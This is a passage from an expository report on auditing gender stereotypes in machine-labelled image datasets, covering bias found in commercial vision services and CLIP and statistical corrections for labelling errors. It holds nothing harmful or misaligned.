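Participants then said whether the association was harmful. Wang and colleagues report that participants judged the link between women and ovens the most harmful and the link between women and hair dryers the least. They judged the link between men and baseball gloves more harmful than the one between men and neckties. The most common explanation of harm (40%) was that the stereotype excludes people, for instance by making others look down on a man who cooks. The next most common (26%) was that it restricts people, for instance by suggesting that women have to make dinner. Nearly everyone who saw no harm said that the association wasn't negative.

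To look for effects on behaviour and belief, the researchers also showed 600 people a page of photo search results that contained mistakes, such as pictures of women that the software had wrongly returned for "oven". Compared with the same mistakes on men, or with neutral mistakes such as "bowl", these mistakes produced no statistically significant change in what people believed about women, how they felt about them or how they labelled new pictures. A single page of results may be too little to change anyone's mind, so the experiment doesn't rule out effects from years of exposure.

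But people did object to the mistakes. In a separate experiment, 100 people rated errors from 0 (not at all harmful to them personally) to 9 (extremely harmful). Women rated errors that fit a stereotype about one point higher than neutral ones, while men's ratings showed no clear difference. These experiments used false labels. People might be less bothered by a photograph that really does show a woman taking a cake out of the oven, and most of the photographs in a co-occurrence count will be genuine examples like this if the labels are reasonably accurate.

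### Stereotyping and other harms

Katzman and colleagues include harm to a group's social standing in their definition of a stereotype. The earlier draft by Wang and colleagues, which shares three authors with that work, treats stereotypes and harm as separate. For example, it is a widespread stereotype that children are bad drivers, but believing this is not necessarily harmful. The definition affects what an audit can claim. A survey can establish that hair dryers are stereotypically female under the looser definition, but the stricter one also requires the analyst to explain how that association keeps women in a subordinate position, which is easier to do for ovens than for hair dryers.

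A skew can also be harmful without being a stereotype. Katzman and colleagues distinguish stereotyping from three other harms to a group's standing:

- Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. Describing one ethnic group as "beautiful" less often than others would do this.
- Erasing a group means failing to recognise it or the things that belong to its identity. A labeller might give European dishes their specific names but call everything else "food".
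- Reifying a group means treating a social category as natural and fixed, as if appearance settled who belongs to it.

The shortage of older people in captions about activities looks more like erasure than stereotyping, at least if annotators saw older people and left out their age. The words for attractiveness fit stereotyping because they make appearance seem more important for women than for men. The finding that people with darker skin appear smaller and further from the centre is harder to classify. Showing them this way doesn't associate them with any object or trait, but it does present them as less worth looking at, which seems closest to erasure. An audit that divides everyone into men and women also risks reifying gender.

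Katzman and colleagues conclude that no measurement method is specific to one harm. A difference in how often labels occur could be a sign of any of the four harms, so they recommend that researchers state which one they are trying to measure. Stating this before counting also makes it harder to choose a harm afterward to fit the data.

### Three reference points for the same oven

Calling a count skewed means comparing it with something else, which could be equal rates for each group, rates in the real world, or what people believe. For the oven in COCO, the choice of comparison changes the conclusion.

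| Reference point | Question | Result for ovens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Do ovens appear equally often in women's and men's pictures? | No: about 2.8% of women's pictures and 1.5% of men's |
| Real-world rates | Do the pictures exaggerate who uses ovens? | Yes, if women account for less than about two-thirds of oven use |
| People's beliefs | Does the skew match a stereotype that people recognise? | Yes: 12 of 23 people link ovens with women, and none with men |

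#### Equal rates

The rates in the table are calculated from Wang and Russakovsky's figures for COCO. By those rates, an oven is 1.9 times as likely to appear in a picture of a woman as in a picture of a man.

Equal rates are useful because an analyst can calculate them from the dataset alone, in the same way for every object. Using them also avoids treating existing inequality as the standard. If women do most of the cooking because others expect them to, a dataset that copies this will still be measured as skewed.

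The disadvantage of expecting equal rates is that it flags every difference, including those for neckties and for objects that nobody considers gendered. *REVISE* questions whether gender parity for every object is the right goal, since men and women do differ in their occupations and activities. Katzman and colleagues go further and argue that forcing different groups to have the same distribution of labels can itself erase a group, because it denies that belonging to the group affects people's lives.

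#### Real-world rates

At COCO's rates, a dataset with equal numbers of pictures of men and women would have women in about 66% of its oven pictures. That percentage overstates women's share of oven use if their actual share in the places photographed is lower, such as 55%, and understates it if their share is higher, such as 80%. None of the studies described here measured the actual share.

This comparison can distinguish a problem in how the pictures were collected from a fact about the world. For example, *REVISE* found that in a large Flickr collection, the tag "mosque" is 30 times as common among pictures from Iran as among those from other countries. Iran may have more mosques, in which case the collection is accurate in this respect.

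But good real-world figures are hard to get. For the oven, an analyst might use a survey of how people spend their time, but would have to choose a country and a year, and COCO mixes pictures from many countries. Photographs are also not a random sample of life. People photograph birthday cakes coming out of the oven more often than frozen chips, so an ordinary set of photographs could differ from the survey.

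A more basic objection is that an accurate association can still be harmful. In their earlier draft, Wang and colleagues point out that employment statistics, which researchers often use to identify stereotypes, show who does a job but not who people think should do it. Similarly, a survey of cooking would show how many men cook, but not whether anyone looks down on them for it.

#### People's beliefs

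Only the third comparison measures stereotypes directly, and it can reveal mistakes in the others. Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected score links ovens, wine glasses and potted plants to men, although people associate all three with women. Wang and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed to reduce bias measured this way could produce more of the errors that people find harmful. Wang and Russakovsky's score, which accounts for base rates, matched people's judgments about the direction of all 13 COCO stereotypes.

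Neither score was good at identifying which objects are stereotypes. Wang and colleagues took the 13 most skewed objects in COCO by each score and found that seven and six of them were among the 13 that people had named. Choosing 13 objects at random would yield about two. In Open Images, the top 249 objects by each score included 124 and 120 of the 249 stereotypes, compared with about 103 for a random choice. An object's skew in Open Images was therefore little help in predicting whether people considered it a stereotype.

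Most of the survey participants were white, the researchers recruited only people who identified as men or women, and all of the stereotypes were American. The 50% rule favours the majority, so it could miss a stereotype that is well known only to the people it hurts. People's reactions also don't always deserve equal weight. When Wang and colleagues asked 300 people about errors on a larger set of objects, men were more upset by errors that broke a stereotype, such as labelling a man's picture "skirt", than by errors that fit one. The researchers suggest this could reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and they don't think developers should design systems around it.

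Surveying people about a service's thousands of labels also takes effort, so Wang and colleagues tried to predict people's answers from a language model's numerical representations of the words. Given one stereotyped and one neutral object, the best model would rank them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It failed to recognise the handbag as a stereotype. Newer language models would probably do better, but the researchers would still want to ask people, because people can explain their answers and disagree with each other.

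#### Choosing between them

*REVISE* says that a metric has "no normative claim on its own" and leaves the user to decide whether a pattern differs enough from the intended distribution to cause problems in a particular application. But its suggestions are less neutral. After reporting that men are more likely to be playing the organ, it proposes collecting more pictures of women playing organs, which makes sense only if the goal is equality. It does acknowledge the tension between showing the world as it is and showing it as people think it should be.

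It seems best to start an audit of stereotypes by comparing the counts with equal rates, which are easy to calculate and will find most candidates. The analyst can then ask a sample of people, preferably including people from the groups shown, whether the largest skews are stereotypes, and look for real-world figures only for those they recognise. The oven is skewed and people recognise the stereotype, so it would be worth finding out who actually uses ovens. The bicycle in Open Images is skewed, but people don't recognise it as a stereotype. An analyst should report it as a skew, and it could still matter to a company that trains self-driving cars, because a detector trained on few images of women on bicycles may be worse at detecting them.

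## When the labelling service applies the stereotype itself

A skew in a machine-labelled count could come from the pictures, the labelling service or both. Researchers can measure how much the service contributes by sending it pictures whose contents they already know and comparing the labels for men with those for women.

### Portraits of members of Congress

Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, tested Google Cloud Vision on images of people with the same job, members of the 115th US Congress. They collected the members' official portraits, in which everyone wears business clothes, faces the camera and fills most of the frame, usually against a plain background and sometimes beside a flag. They also collected 198,170 images that the members tweeted between January 2017 and June 2018, which vary as much as the pictures in an ordinary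 dataset.

Crowdworkers checked Google's labels for 9,250 of the tweeted images. For each image, they saw five words and ticked those that applied. Some of the words were labels that Google had returned for the image with a score of at least 0.75, and the others were taken at random from other images. The crowdworkers also recorded whether they saw any men, women or children. The sample was weighted towards images with rare labels and images from under-represented groups of politicians, so its percentages aren't representative of the tweets as a whole.

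The workers usually ticked Google's labels and left the random ones unticked, and they agreed with a label more often when Google's score for it was higher. The labels therefore had high precision. Recall was worse, particularly for women. At the time, Google's object detector distinguished men from women. The first two rows below show how often it detected the people in the images.

| Measure | Women | Men |
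|---|---|---|
| Recall in the portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% |
| Recall in the tweeted images | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| Labels per portrait about the body and physical traits | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Labels per portrait about occupation | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The portraits are nearly uniform, so differences between the photographs are unlikely to explain the gap of ten percentage points. The cause of the gap of about 20 points on Twitter is less clear. Women may have been smaller or further from the camera in the tweeted images, as they are in COCO, so the photographers' framing could explain part of that gap.

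### Correct labels that still differ by group

The last two rows of the table are evidence of content bias, which means that a service reports different subsets of the correct labels for different groups when the picture content is the same. In an example from Schwemmer and colleagues, if equal shares of the men and women in a set of pictures wear suits, an unbiased service will return "suit" equally often for both.

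Precision can't reveal this bias, because every label a service returns can be correct while the choice of labels follows a stereotype. A photograph has far more correct labels than any service returns, and Google returned about five for each tweeted image.

Google returned "hairstyle" for more than half of the congresswomen but very few of the congressmen. By the researchers' count, women were only about 1.1 times as likely as men to have visible hair. "Television presenter" was the only occupation that Google returned more often for women. Men more often received "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". The averages in the table come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, race and party, so the gaps between men and women aren't explained by, for example, the women being younger.

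The comparison is imperfect because the researchers checked only whether hair was visible. Women's hair may have been longer or more elaborately styled, which would make "hairstyle" a more natural description. Some labels are also too vague to check. Google returned "smile" for over 90% of the women and under 25% of the men, whereas one of the researchers counted smiles on 91% of the women and 86% of the men. But that researcher found many expressions borderline, and the paper recommends avoiding the label.

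Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft's service produced similar patterns on the portraits. Amazon returned "attorney" and "executive" for men, and "home decor", "teen", "girl" and "kid" for women, although nobody in the set was younger than 34. Microsoft returned "kitchen" and "cake" for portraits of women that contained neither. These labels are false, so they go beyond content bias. In an audit, each false label would add a woman to the count for kitchens or cakes.

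### What politicians appeared to tweet

Google's image labels seemed to show that congresswomen and congressmen tweet different kinds of pictures. The images women tweeted had more labels about girls, fashion and appearance, while those men tweeted had more about officials, vehicles, technology and the military. About 5% of the women's images had the label "girl", compared with 1.5% of the men's.

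Google also returned "girl" for portraits of adult congresswomen, so the women's images would have received the label more often even if all the politicians had tweeted pictures of themselves. Without the portraits, a researcher could easily have published the difference in labels as a finding about political communication. Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that Google's labels are too biased for studying gender differences in what politicians post.

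Their test shows that the gap is unreliable, but it doesn't show how much of it is false. Congresswomen may really tweet more pictures of girls. The portraits also contain no vehicles, so they can't show whether Google is more likely to report a car when a man is standing next to it, which is the kind of error that matters most for a count of people and objects.

### Changing only the face

Congressmen and congresswomen differ in hair, make-up and clothes as well as in their faces, so we can't tell from the portraits which of these affected the labels. In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) changed only the face. They collected 64,500 pictures by searching Google Images for 129 job titles, then used a neural network to make each face look more feminine or more masculine in seven steps.

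The network compresses a face into a code that contains as little information about gender as possible. It then rebuilds the face from the code and a gender value that the researchers choose. The researchers kept only the changes to facial skin, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same. They also held other features fixed, such as smiling and apparent age.

They sent the altered pictures to four services and calculated how often each label appeared at each step, relative to the gender-neutral midpoint. The slope of a line fitted to these values measures how strongly the label depends on the face. A negative slope means the label is more common with feminine faces.

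| Service | More common with feminine faces | More common with masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Model (−0.261), secretary (−0.140), nurse (−0.073) | Blue-collar worker (0.056), spokesperson (0.040), engineer (0.038) |
| Amazon | Nurse (−0.031) | Attorney (0.113), executive (0.055) |
| IBM | Television reporter (−0.155), nurse (−0.046) | Scientist (0.254), cardiologist (0.140) |
| Clarifai | Secretary (−0.273), receptionist (−0.268), shopping (−0.058) | Film director (0.342), surgeon (0.087) |

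The scale runs from −2 to 2, but the faces used to train the network lie between −1 and 1. Over that narrower range, Clarifai's slope for "secretary" means the label appears about 1.75 times as often at the feminine end as at the masculine end. Google's slope for "engineer" means a difference of only about 8%. Some results contradict stereotypes. For example, IBM's service returned "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often for feminine faces.

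This is strong evidence that the services respond to gender itself, because so little else in the pictures changed. The effect of a real person's gender could be larger, since hair and clothes would add to it. The published tables list only labels with a slope steeper than 0.03, so they don't show what share of labels is unaffected. Nearly all of the listed labels are occupations, which a viewer often has to guess. No one has tested whether a feminine face makes a service less likely to report a bicycle.

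Joo and Kärkkäinen also altered the faces to look more Black or more white, and found weaker effects. The only Google label in their results was "beauty", which was slightly more common with whiter faces. IBM's labels included "President of the U.S." and "first lady", both more common with Blacker faces, possibly because of photographs of the Obamas.

### Changing only the background

Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) did the opposite experiment in *To “See” is to Stereotype*. They cut the people out of the 597 grey T-shirt portraits from their earlier tests and pasted each one onto eight backgrounds, which crowdworkers had rated from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). They collected labels from five services in December 2019. As in the 2021 repeat of their earlier test, they took each person's gender from the majority of the gendered labels.

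The same 307 women and 290 men appeared against every background. The table shows the results for the two services that most consistently recognised both the backgrounds and people's gender. The rest of the 597 pictures in each row had no clear gender label.

| Background | Median rating | Clarifai: women | Clarifai: men | Amazon: women | Amazon: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | – | 128 | 359 | 329 | 67 |
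| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 370 | 115 | 9 | 46 |
| Nursery | 4 | 217 | 325 | 40 | 148 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 191 | 334 | 18 | 73 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 164 | 412 | 0 | 21 |
| University classroom | 5 | 173 | 283 | 126 | 348 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 57 | 342 | 5 | 177 |
| Sports bar | 7 | 250 | 307 | 31 | 43 |
| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 17 | 404 | 0 | 208 |

The background affected Clarifai's gender labels, though not always in the direction of a stereotype. Clarifai labelled 370 people as women in the wedding dress shop and 17 in the garage. It labelled 191 as women in the home kitchen and 57 in the professional kitchen. But the sports bar, which the crowdworkers considered masculine, had the second-highest number of people labelled as women. Clarifai also labelled more people as women on six of the eight backgrounds than on plain white.

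Amazon's service, by contrast, lost almost all of its labels for women once there was a background, and in most scenes it gave most people no gender label. The services return a limited number of labels, so labels for the scene may have displaced labels for the person.

The stereotype sometimes made Clarifai more accurate. Clarifai was better at identifying women in the wedding shop than against a plain white background, and much worse in the garage. Barlas and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A developer who chooses the service with the best average accuracy could therefore end up with one that relies heavily on the scene.

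The experiment used only one picture of each place, so a different garage might have produced a different number, and the pasted figures can look artificial. Even so, a change from 370 to 17 with the same people is too large to dismiss.

### Why identity and object are no longer independent

These experiments reveal a circularity in the method. It attributes any co-occurrence above or below chance to the pictures, which is valid only if the software's mistakes about the person don't depend on the object, and vice versa. If the software uses a garage as evidence that someone is a man, then the finding that men appear in garages comes partly from the software.

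The figures for Clarifai show how large the problem can be. Together, the wedding shop and garage pictures form a small dataset in which gender and place are unrelated, because women make up 51% of the people in each place. Clarifai recognised the background in every picture, so mistakes about the place can't affect the result.

| Place | Actual share of women | Share of women by Clarifai's labels |
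|---|---|---|
| Wedding dress shop | 51% | 76% (370 of 485) |
| Mechanic's garage | 51% | 4% (17 of 421) |

An analyst who used these labels would report an extreme stereotype in a dataset that has none, and adding more pictures of the same kind would only make the false result look more certain.

The scene can bias the gender label, and a person's apparent gender can bias the labels for the scene. These errors need different remedies. Classifying identity from a crop of the person limits the scene's effect on the gender label. In a photo of a mechanic, this crop removes the garage but not the overalls or the spanner. A crop of the face alone removes more, but excludes people who have turned away from the camera.

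Cropping doesn't stop the person from affecting the object labels, because the labelling service still receives the whole picture. *Gender Slopes* suggests that this happens at least for occupations. The background experiment also points to a link between gender labels and object labels in Microsoft's service. The service recognised the same kindergarten room in 82% of the pictures where it labelled the person a woman, 67% where it labelled the person a man and 58% where it gave no gender label. But it recognised the wedding shop less often when it labelled the person a woman.

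An analyst could request object labels for a sample of images twice, with the people visible and then covered, and check whether the association changes. This seems more useful than labelling only the covered images, because covering people also hides anything they wear or hold, and the shape of the covered area might still suggest a man or a woman.

### People without a human label

Sometimes a service returns no word for a human being. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, in *Person, Human, Neither*, looked for labels such as "person", "human" and "people" in the results for the 597 grey T-shirt portraits. Amazon and Microsoft returned such a label for every portrait, but Google returned none for 492, although it did return "face" for 482 of those.

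Google gave no human label to 289 of the 307 women (94%), compared with 203 of the 290 men (70%). It missed 91 of the 104 Black women (88%), a lower rate than for Asian, Latina or white women. Barlas and colleagues report that Black women had the highest error rates, but in Google's results they had only the highest number of errors, because the dataset contains more Black women than people in any other group.

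Google's limit of ten labels may explain much of this, because extra labels about a woman's hair and face could push "person" off the list. Content bias in one kind of label could therefore cause missing labels of another kind. An analyst can test this by raising the limit and checking whether the gap between men and women shrinks.

### Labels about looks

In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested Clarifai and Amazon on photographs of 400 people, half with Down syndrome and half without. Half of the 400 were women. The paper is from the proceedings of a 2023 conference, so the tests are older than its date suggests. Clarifai returned 316 labels about attractiveness for women and 135 for men. Labels about education and skills were more common for men. These patterns appeared for people with and without Down syndrome.

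The photographs are less closely matched than the Congress portraits. The pictures of people without Down syndrome came from a collection of famous people, and female celebrities may pose for more glamorous photographs than male ones. The grey T-shirt portraits avoid this problem. When Barlas and colleagues repeated their 2018 test of those portraits in 2021, Clarifai and Imagga still returned words such as "pretty" more often for women.

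Rondina and colleagues also found an error that matters for counting companions. Every photograph showed one person, but Clarifai returned "person" for only 56 of the 400, while Amazon returned it for 399. Clarifai defines "people" as a group, so an analyst might reasonably use that label to find pictures with more than one person. These results suggest that the "people" label would be unreliable for this purpose.

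### Giving CLIP the services' labels

The bias also appears outside commercial services. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with text, can score how well any word fits a picture. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) tested it on portraits of members of Congress, using as possible labels all the words that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for those portraits.

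CLIP attached words about hair and appearance, such as "blonde", more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "newsreader", "television presenter" and "judge". This pattern resembles Google's, although CLIP could choose only from words the commercial services had already produced.

The threshold also affected the result. When CLIP attached only labels that scored at least 4%, it used "executive" and "military person" for men but not for women. At 0.5%, it used them for both, and the labels most typical of men became words such as "suit" and "tie". A threshold can therefore turn a small difference in scores into a label that only one group receives. Lowering the threshold didn't remove the bias. In a separate test with 300 occupations, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women at 0.5%,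 and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

More recent work suggests that such models still have the problem. Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, compared 220 face photographs with 150 phrases about work and other activities, and found gender-linked associations. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) cites research in which versions of CLIP link women with nursing, but warns that spurious features of the test pictures can distort measurements of gender bias. An analyst who replaces a commercial service with an open model would still need to test that model for bias.

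### Are the services unsuitable for this work?

Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that the bias makes these services "unsuitable for gender-related analyses". Counting objects by perceived gender is such an analysis, so if they are right, the method fails with every service they tested. There are three main replies.

#### High precision

People usually agree with Google's confident labels, which is a good reason to believe a label that is present. But high precision is a weak defence of the method, because a co-occurrence count also depends on missing labels and can be wrong even if every reported label is correct. The crowdworkers' check barely tests for missing labels, because the extra words they saw came at random from other images and rarely applied.

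#### Later changes to the models

Companies can reduce a bias once researchers have measured it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes how the companies named in *Gender Shades* updated their gender classifiers and substantially reduced the gaps in error rates, especially for darker-skinned women. Content bias is harder to measure and fix because, while each face had one expected answer, there is no agreed list of the five or ten labels that a service should return for a street scene.

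Updates can also make a service worse. Amazon's recall for women in the grey T-shirt portraits fell by half between 2018 and 2021, while Clarifai's rose from 41% to 58%. Google removed its gender labels, a decision that Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* links to the company's principle of avoiding unfair bias. Without those labels, the service can still be more likely to apply "nurse" when an image shows a woman's face.

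#### Checking individual labels

The third reply is more convincing, and Schwemmer and colleagues partly accept it. They write that the services may still be useful where gender bias has no effect, but recommend thorough validation before any use. Lockhart (2020), in *Gender bias in image labeling systems*, describes the study he co-wrote as a framework for people who investigate biased systems and people who use them in research.

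The validation has to cover the labels the analyst will count. Makhortykh and colleagues relied on evidence that Amazon Rekognition is about as good as humans at counting people and identifying their gender, and *New Job, New Gender?* checked Face++ on gender and age. Neither check would show whether a service reports a stove as often for men standing at one as for women. Makhortykh and colleagues also treated smiles as a sign of warmth. The Congress results are a reason for caution when comparing men's and women's smiles, although that test used image labels, which are separate from Rekognition's face analysis.

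To validate "stove", a person who hasn't seen the service's labels first has to find the pictures that contain stoves. Choosing pictures that already have the label would leave out every stove the service missed. The analyst then compares how often the service returned "stove" for the pictures of men and the pictures of women. The result applies only to that label, service and kind of picture.

"Unsuitable" seems right for labels about looks, age, expressions and jobs, where the evidence of bias is strong and comes from several services. For concrete objects, it is a sensible default until someone has checked the label. The evidence doesn't justify a permanent ban on object labels, because the Congress portraits contain few objects and *Gender Slopes* reports mainly occupations. But object labels can be biased too, as when Microsoft's service labelled kitchens that weren't there.

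### How far the old figures still apply

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the Congress test on the current commercial services. The latest repeat of any of these experiments with the same pictures seems to be from August 2021. Google has since replaced its label model and no longer returns the gender labels behind the recall figures of 75.5% and 85.8%, so an analyst shouldn't use those figures to correct a new count.

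The underlying weakness may well remain. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tests four open models on generated pictures of faceless figures in 15 occupational settings. A person checked every picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender, so a model that names a gender can rely only on the setting and its own defaults. The paper concludes that the models suppress female representations when the picture is ambiguous. This shows that newer models can still have a gender bias, but it doesn't give an error rate for Google or Amazon.

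Repeating the original test would be cheap because the Congress portraits are in the public domain and few enough to fit within Google's free monthly allowance.

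## How labelling errors distort the counts, and how to correct them

An analyst who knows how often a service misses an object, and how often it reports one that isn't there, can work out what those errors do to a count. Take 1,000 pictures of one group, 200 of which show a laptop. With a recall of 60%, the service reports 120 of the 200. If it also reports a laptop in 1% of the other 800 pictures, that adds 8 false labels, so the observed rate is 12.8% instead of 20%. The general formula is:

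observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of pictures without the object that receive the label anyway. It differs from the share of labels that are wrong, which here is 6% (8 of 128), while the false-positive rate is 1%. Many statistical papers instead use specificity, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

### Three worked cases

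#### Laptops: the service misses more of the women's

Suppose laptops appear in 20% of men's pictures and 20% of women's. The service never reports a laptop that isn't there, but its recall for laptops is 60% in men's pictures and 45% in women's. The observed rates are therefore 0.60 × 20% = 12% and 0.45 × 20% = 9%, so laptops appear to be 1.33 times as common in men's pictures, although the true ratio is 1.

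The same errors can also hide an association. If laptops appeared in 18% of pictures of men and 24% of pictures of women, the observed rate would be 10.8% for both.

If the service makes errors at the same rate for both groups, it can't create a gap. If recall is equal and there are no false labels, the ratio between the groups' rates stays correct. Equal false-positive rates shrink the ratio because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, true bicycle rates of 5% and 2.5% are measured as 4.95% and 2.98%, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.66. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general rule that the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.79. It warns that this shrinkage can mislead someone trying to show that a gap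 is small.

#### Vehicles: the classifier confuses men and women at random

Now suppose the object labels are perfect, the dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and vehicles appear with 30% of the men and 10% of the women. The identity classifier mislabels 10% of men as women and 10% of women as men, whether or not there is a vehicle. The people it labels men are 90% men and 10% women, so their observed rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. The observed rate for the people it labels women is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. The ratio of the men's rate to the women's falls from 3 to 2.33.

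*ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves a general version of this result for software that guesses people's race from their names and addresses. The gap shrinks by a fraction equal to the share of wrong labels in one labelled group plus the share in the other. Here that is 10% + 10%, so the 20-point gap shrinks by a fifth, to 16 points.

The distortion is greater when one group is much smaller than the other. In a dataset of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, the classifier correctly labels 900 women but also labels 900 men as women. Half of the people labelled as women are therefore men, so the observed vehicle rate for women is 20% and the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5.

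The proof by Chasalow and colleagues assumes that people of the same race in the same place have the same outcomes, whatever their names. The equivalent assumption for pictures is that women whom the classifier mistakes for men are no more likely than other women to be near a vehicle. That will often be false, since overalls and short hair may affect the classifier's output and also be more common among women near vehicles.

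#### Bicycles: the object changes the identity label

In the last case, bicycles appear with 500 of 10,000 men and 500 of 10,000 women, or 5% of each. The classifier's only error is labelling 10% of the women with bicycles as men.

| | People with that label | With a bicycle | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled men | 10,050 | 550 | 5.47% |
| Labelled women | 9,950 | 450 | 4.52% |

The labelling errors raise the ratio from 1 to about 1.21, creating an association even though the classifier got only 50 of the 20,000 labels wrong (99.75% accuracy).

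*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how large such errors can become when software infers race from where people live. In its invented example, a bank approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The true gap in approval rates between the groups is 40 percentage points, but assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group gives a gap of 100 points. A classifier makes the same kind of mistake when it uses a garage as evidence that someone is a man.

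Marking people as "unclear" when the classifier is unsure doesn't necessarily help. If the classifier gave the 50 women with bicycles no label instead of calling them men, the rates would be 5% and 4.52%, and the false ratio would still be 1.11. Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested a similar rule on about 17 million mortgage applications. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of unclassified applicants from 6.5% to 63%, and the software exaggerated the racial gaps more.

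### Which errors hide an association and which create one

| Error | Effect on the ratio between groups |
|---|---|
| Equal recall, no false labels | None, though both rates are too low |
| Equal recall, equal false-positive rates | Moves it towards 1 |
| Different recall for each group | Can create, exaggerate, hide or reverse an association |
| Identity errors unrelated to the object | Move it towards 1 |
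| Identity errors linked to the object | Can create, exaggerate, hide or reverse an association |

Labelling errors can make associations appear where there are none, as well as weaken real ones. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call it a widespread misconception that errors only weaken associations. They used 448,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and added labels from Perspective, a toxicity classifier that was 92% accurate on them. In a regression using Perspective's labels, they found a small negative relationship between toxicity and likes, which was not detectable when they used the human labels. Of the 48 studies they reviewed that used automated text classifiers, 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results.

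A larger dataset doesn't remove any of these errors, because the observed rates converge to the wrong values as more pictures are added. In the bicycle example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.07 to 1.37. With a million men and a million women, it would be 1.20 to 1.22, which looks far more convincing even though the estimated ratio is just as wrong.

### Drawing the validation sample

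All of the corrections need people to label some of the pictures. The analyst can get most from a limited number of hand labels by stratifying the sample, which means sampling separately from each combination of group and object:

1. Sort the pictures by the machine's labels, for example into perceived women with a reported laptop, perceived women without one, the same two categories for men, and people whom the classifier couldn't label.
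2. Draw pictures at random from each category, taking a larger share of the small ones, and record the probability of choosing each picture.
3. Ask people who haven't seen the machine's labels to record the perceived gender and whether there is a laptop.
4. Weight each picture by 1 divided by its probability of being chosen.

Leaving out the weights can greatly distort the estimate of recall. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 pictures of women contain a laptop, and the service applies the label "laptop" to 900 of those 2,000 and no others. The analyst checks 300 of the 900 labelled pictures and 300 of the 9,100 unlabelled ones, and finds a laptop in all of the first 300 and about 36 of the second. Without weights, the estimated recall is 300 / 336, or 89%. But each labelled picture in the sample represents 3 pictures and each unlabelled one about 30, so the weighted estimate is about 900 / (900 + 1,092),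 or 45%, which matches the true recall of 900 / 2,000. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which corrects a classifier of police crash reports, makes the general point that how researchers draw a validation sample determines which error rates they can estimate from it.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The simplest correction rearranges the formula for the observed rate. It takes its name from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

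true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the laptops, this gives 0.12 / 0.60 = 20% for men and 0.09 / 0.45 = 20% for women, so the false association disappears. The analyst has to measure recall separately for each group, because using the average recall of 52.5% for both would give 22.9% and 17.1%, and the ratio would still be 1.33.

The corrected ratio is only as precise as the recall estimates. If the analyst measures recall on 100 laptop pictures per group, the 95% interval for the corrected ratio is about 0.76 to 1.31, however large the dataset is. With 1,000 per group, it narrows to 0.92 to 1.09.

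An interval that treats recall as known exactly is therefore too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a practical way to avoid this. It measured a classifier's error rates on 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments. It then repeated the correction 10,000 times, randomly redrawing both the data and the error rates each time, and took the interval from the spread of results.

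The formula also has some less obvious requirements:

- The error rates must be the same in the validation sample and in the pictures that the analyst wants to correct.
- Recall must use the same unit as the count. *Catching One in Five* (2026) mentions this problem in its own correction of an automated judge. If a service finds each of six bicycles in a rack half the time, independently of the others, it will report at least one of them in 98% of such pictures. A recall of 50% per bicycle would then be far too low for a count of pictures.
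- Recall must be well above the false-positive rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. If a service never returns the word "pram", the formula can't recover the number of prams.

#### A test on generated faces

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) applied the same algebra to images and called the method CLEAM. They collected hand labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. They then compared the share of women in these labels with the share from a classifier, before and after correcting the classifier's share.

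| Images | Classifier and its average accuracy | Share of women, by hand | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | ResNet-18, 97% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | VGG-16, 86% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion, asked for the face of "an individual" | CLIP, 98.7% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |

In the first row, the correction reduces the error from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true share. Across four gender-neutral prompts for Stable Diffusion, it reduced the average error from 5.75% to 0.44%. Teo and colleagues point out that some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 0.32% to 2.35%, which are smaller than the error from an uncorrected classifier.

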